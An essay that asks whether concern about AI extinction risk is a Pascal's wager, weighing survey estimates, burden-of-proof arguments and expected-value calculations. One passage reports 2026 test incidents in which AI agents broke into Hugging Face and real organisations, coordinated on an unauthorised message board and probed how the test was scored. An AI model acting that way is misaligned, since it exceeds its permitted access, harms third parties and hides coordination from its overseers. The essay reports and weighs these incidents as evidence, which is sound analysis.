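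Yudkowsky is less tolerant of long odds than many of his critics assume. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he rejects building a life plan on odds of 1 in 10,000, however large the prize, because he thinks such plans almost always fail. In another discussion he said he wouldn't take on a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, though he sometimes avoids dangers that unlikely. He makes an exception for chances that people have underestimated, citing the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%, and Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

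### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, proposes that nobody should dismiss a risk of 1 in a million or more as Pascalian, because people already guard against risks of that size. Pilots train repeatedly for jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the post puts the chance of such a collision at 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

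Most published estimates for AI are far above that threshold. The largest survey, from late 2023, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, while the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave it 0.38%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but he did not limit this to extinction.

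In a more recent survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Their median answer was 80%. This estimate covers only whether very capable AI will exist, which is one part of the case for taking AI risk seriously, and not whether such an AI would be dangerous.

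Critics who object that the probabilities are tiny are mistaken about what most people who worry about AI believe, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. The estimates may still be poorly founded. Amodei's figure is more than 60 times the superforecasters', partly because they answered different questions and partly because there is no shared method for answering either. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to go into AI safety, so a poll of that field would overstate how alarmed experts are in general.

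### Who has to prove what?

The philosopher Huw Price answers both complaints. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harm that AI was already doing. (Price is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was also defending his own field.)

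Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests using airline safety as a starting point for deciding how much risk to accept from a technology that could kill everyone. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about 3 serious accidents a year, airlines have roughly 1 serious accident in every 10 million flights, which he treats as a very rough upper limit.

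Price replies to the complaint that the probabilities have no basis by arguing that AI differs from *Challenger* only in degree. Nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and people who manage risks often have to rely on disputed expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands exact figures. But the shuttle's engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that might escape human control.

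Price calls Pascal's mugging a reasonable objection to his principle. If a risk needs less probability to be taken seriously the worse the disaster would be, someone can forbid almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that we should rely on the judgment of the experts who raise a concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny" anyway.

Szabo puts the burden of proof on people who predict disaster, while Price puts it on people who dismiss it. Their disagreement shrinks once we consider which precautions the proof is supposed to justify. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. That justifies paying some researchers to study the danger, but it would not by itself justify banning a technology that might save more than 800 people. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how much a precaution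 would sacrifice as well as on how bad the disaster would be. Price mostly asks people to take the risk seriously, which requires little sacrifice, while Szabo mostly objects to requests for substantial funds.

### Nobody is safer for believing

The ordinary case for worrying about AI lacks two of the four parts of a wager argument. It involves no threat to punish doubters, and what a person stands to lose doesn't depend on whether they believed or helped. A machine that killed everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal would kill believers, donors and sceptics alike. So nobody has a selfish reason to believe in the danger, and people have a reason to act on it only if acting makes the catastrophe less likely.

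The other two parts, a credence above zero and the rule to maximise expected utility, are present but matter less. People who worry about AI usually claim a credence well above zero. They do multiply probabilities by outcomes, but at a probability of 5%, someone who ignores tiny probabilities or caps how bad an outcome can be will generally reach the same conclusion as someone who does neither.

Several steps in the case for AI risk, unlike the threat of punishment after death, have consequences that people can look for before any disaster happens. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI designed to create medicines instead generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. That result supports part of the argument about misuse, although designing a molecule on a computer is much easier than making and using a weapon.

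Evidence emerged in 2026 of AI systems acting outside their instructions. In July, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

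These incidents are evidence that a capable system may do things nobody wanted in order to reach its goal. If someone thought a catastrophe was 5% likely, and that such incidents were twice as likely if the danger was real, she should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. If years of similar tests had shown no such behaviour, she should have lowered it.

The incidents don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. The systems were taking hacking tests, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than it would have been during an unrelated task. Finding out how a test is scored is also a narrow aim, and it doesn't suggest that the systems would persistently try to survive or gain power. People detected the attacks and could respond. Someone who expects AI to cause ordinary security problems that engineers will gradually learn to prevent could have predicted the same events.

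The last step is the hardest to test, because nobody can find out by experiment whether humanity would permanently lose control of a far more capable system. Some critics complain that the most alarming theories predict nothing unusual until everyone is dead. Defenders reply that a sceptic who expects AI to become very capable but remain harmless makes the same predictions up to that point. They are right that the evidence so far can't settle which view is correct.

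### One person's share of the work

A harder version of the charge accepts that the risk is large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and all possible safety work would reduce it to 9%. If 100,000 people share the work equally, each reduces the risk by 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. Someone who makes a small donation might reduce it by 1 in a billion. She can be right that the risk is large and still be almost certain that her donation won't prevent the disaster.

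Voters are in a similar position. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a simple estimate of the chance that one vote will decide an election is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. Suppose 10 million people live in a country, all of them vote, k is 1, and the better party would make each of them 500 dollars better off. The expected benefit of a vote is

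1/10,000,000 × 10,000,000 × 500 = 500 dollars

In a country with 100 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the election is ten times smaller, but ten times as many people benefit, so the expected benefit is still 500 dollars. A person who votes for this reason isn't making Pascal's mistake, even though she will probably never decide an election.

The same calculation for AI, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, gives these results:

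| Chance that one person's effort prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

Whether 8 lives is a good result depends on the effort required. In Wilkinson's example, a 2,000 dollar donation to a malaria charity saves one life, so 16,000 dollars would save eight. A person who can get a 1 in a billion chance by giving 100 dollars should prefer it to the malaria charity if she trusts the figures. If it would take her whole career, she could easily do more good by earning money and donating some of it to fight malaria. She would then have a reason to work on something else, based on an ordinary comparison of how much good each option does, without accusing anyone of making a wager argument.

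Unlike a voter, who knows which candidate her vote will help and has some idea from past elections how close the result will be, a person who works on AI safety may not know whether she is helping. Her research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development, or reassure people about a system that isn't safe. If she thinks there is a 6 in 10 billion chance that her work prevents the catastrophe and a 5 in 10 billion chance that it causes one, the difference is 1 in 10 billion, or 0.8 expected lives saved. A slightly different guess about either number could make the result negative.

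Her work must also achieve something that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, a critic of Yudkowsky's institute argued that donations to it matter only if humanity survives with the institute's help and would have died without it. Defenders answered that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. That was reasonable in 2012, but it is less convincing now that universities and AI companies do similar research.

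A talk in support of the institute had tried to estimate its chance of making the difference by multiplying four guesses:

- 80% that people will eventually build advanced AI
- 80% that it would kill us without safeguards
- 40% that people will manage to build the safeguards
- 30% that the institute's current work will be the reason they manage

The product is about 7.7%. Yudkowsky did not endorse every number, but he said a 7% chance of a large payoff is a normal reason to act, since people start companies at such odds. A critic thought the 30% was far too high. If it were 0.1%, the product would be about 1 in 3,900, and a donor who gave one ten-thousandth of the budget would have about a 1 in 39 million chance of making the difference.

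Yudkowsky thinks we should judge the effort as a whole, because any large project that either succeeds or fails gives each contributor a tiny chance of being decisive. In his view, the case for the effort is a Pascal's wager only if the entire route to success has a tiny probability and someone uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point, that each person's low chance of solving an important problem can't justify nobody working on it.

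Judging the effort as a whole is a good test because it separates tiny chances that add up over many attempts from those that don't. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing a serious injury, which comes to about 20% if someone does it every day for 80 years. But if the mugger is lying, a million people who pay him save nobody. AI safety work might resemble either case. The chances add up if many small improvements each make systems a little safer, but all the contributors fail together if the danger is imaginary or no amount of research could remove it.

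### Astronomical numbers of future lives

So far the calculations have counted only people alive today. The argument comes much closer to a wager when it includes everyone who might live in the future. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) recalls criticising scientists who thought it reassuring to show that the chance of particle colliders destroying the Earth was no more than 2 in 100,000. Multiplied by the number of people then alive, that limit allows an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. Kent's very rough figure is 10^13 lives if future people are included.

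His second figure implies a future with about 5 × 10^17 people. If their lives count, a donor with a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction can expect to save 500 lives. Without them, she can expect to save 0.000008. Her whole reason for donating depends on a guess about how many people will ever live, and if someone doubts her odds, she can always imagine a larger future to compensate. Yudkowsky also thinks that future galaxies matter far more than everyone alive today, but he considers the probabilities substantial, so he doesn't need to rely on odds like hers.

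There is a second small probability in these calculations, which is the chance that the enormous future will happen at all. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. People who get through this century can then expect their descendants to survive for another

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 centuries

If 10 billion people are born each century, that is 90 billion future lives, less than one five-millionth of the figure Kent's estimate implies. A future of a million centuries would require the risk to fall to about 1 in a million per century. That might happen if, for example, people spread to other planets or learned to control dangerous technology permanently. But anyone who says the danger is high now needs a reason to expect it to fall that low later. This weakens arguments that depend on astronomical numbers without weakening the case for protecting people who are already alive.

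Kent's own proposal shows how hard it is to decide when a probability is too small to act on. He wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory, which might make computers much more powerful, because he would rather humans made such a discovery before AI did. He gives a 1% credence to one route to that outcome in the medium term. He adds that credences a thousand times smaller would still justify the research, unless considerations like Pascal's mugging greatly reduce the value of the result. If so, his case for the research depends very little on the evidence behind his estimate.

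Kent says that before people trust a product of a small probability and a huge impact, they need a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact. They also need to search for other hypotheses with an equal or larger product. He admits he doesn't have definitive answers for his own proposal.

Very small probabilities need not cause this problem if they are well supported. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that if detailed astronomical observations showed that a new telescope had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure at face value. On this view, a probability is Pascalian when somebody more or less made it up, so it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The post's author prefers to reduce a doubtful estimate by some factor and then use it, much as Karnofsky adjusts rough estimates towards a prior.

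Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, draws a related distinction between two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord asks for the same amount and promises to release medicine that would save millions of children, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is extremely unlikely but fits what we know about weather, whereas the magic would force us to give up our whole understanding of the world. He concludes that people are permitted to ignore outcomes that could happen only if theories they hardly believe were true.

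An AI catastrophe would break no law of nature, and it isn't outlandish in this sense to someone who finds the five steps fairly plausible. Someone who is almost certain that machines can't become much more capable than people might be entitled to ignore it. Kaczmarek's rule therefore explains why each side finds the other's reaction absurd, but it doesn't settle the dispute about AI.

### Four questions to ask

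Four questions help to separate an ordinary argument about risk from a wager argument.

| | Who sets the stake? | Does the harm depend on belief or help? | Could evidence lower the credence? | Is the opposite claim as well supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's wager | Religious teaching | Yes | Not before death | Rival gods; disputed |
| Pascal's mugging | The mugger | Yes | Very little | Nearly |
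| Roko's basilisk, popular version | Whoever tells the story | Yes | Evidence about AI design might | Rival AIs; nobody can rank them |
| Ordinary case for AI risk | The number of people alive | No | Yes, for most steps | Disputed, but people can compare the evidence |
| Tiny chance of saving an astronomical future | A guess about the future | No | Very little | Often unknown |

None of these answers is decisive on its own. For example, a donor who relies on a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving a vast future isn't afraid of punishment, but her reasoning still depends on a stake that somebody can raise at will and a probability that nobody can check.

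The last question is the hardest for AI, because some people think that not building it would also be dangerous. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben deliberately puts the argument in Pascal's form, starting from the claim that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit. He requires the chance to be plausible to exclude cases such as the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole that swallows the Earth. If human extinction is an infinite loss and AI might plausibly cause it, nobody should build AI. But humanity might also die out because it lacked a superintelligent AI to protect it. Leben says that the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, so we should build it.

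As with the rival gods, the two infinite losses don't cancel. With finite losses, the answer depends on the probabilities. If the chance of extinction is 10% with AI and 1% without it, building AI adds an expected 0.09 × 8 billion = 720 million deaths, which its benefits would have to outweigh.

Leben's second catastrophe also requires humanity never to build the AI that could save it, whereas people who worry about AI often ask only for a delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century of some other disaster that only a superintelligent AI could prevent. Waiting 20 years would then add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if it reduced the danger from AI from 10% to 9%, but not if it reduced it only to 9.9%.
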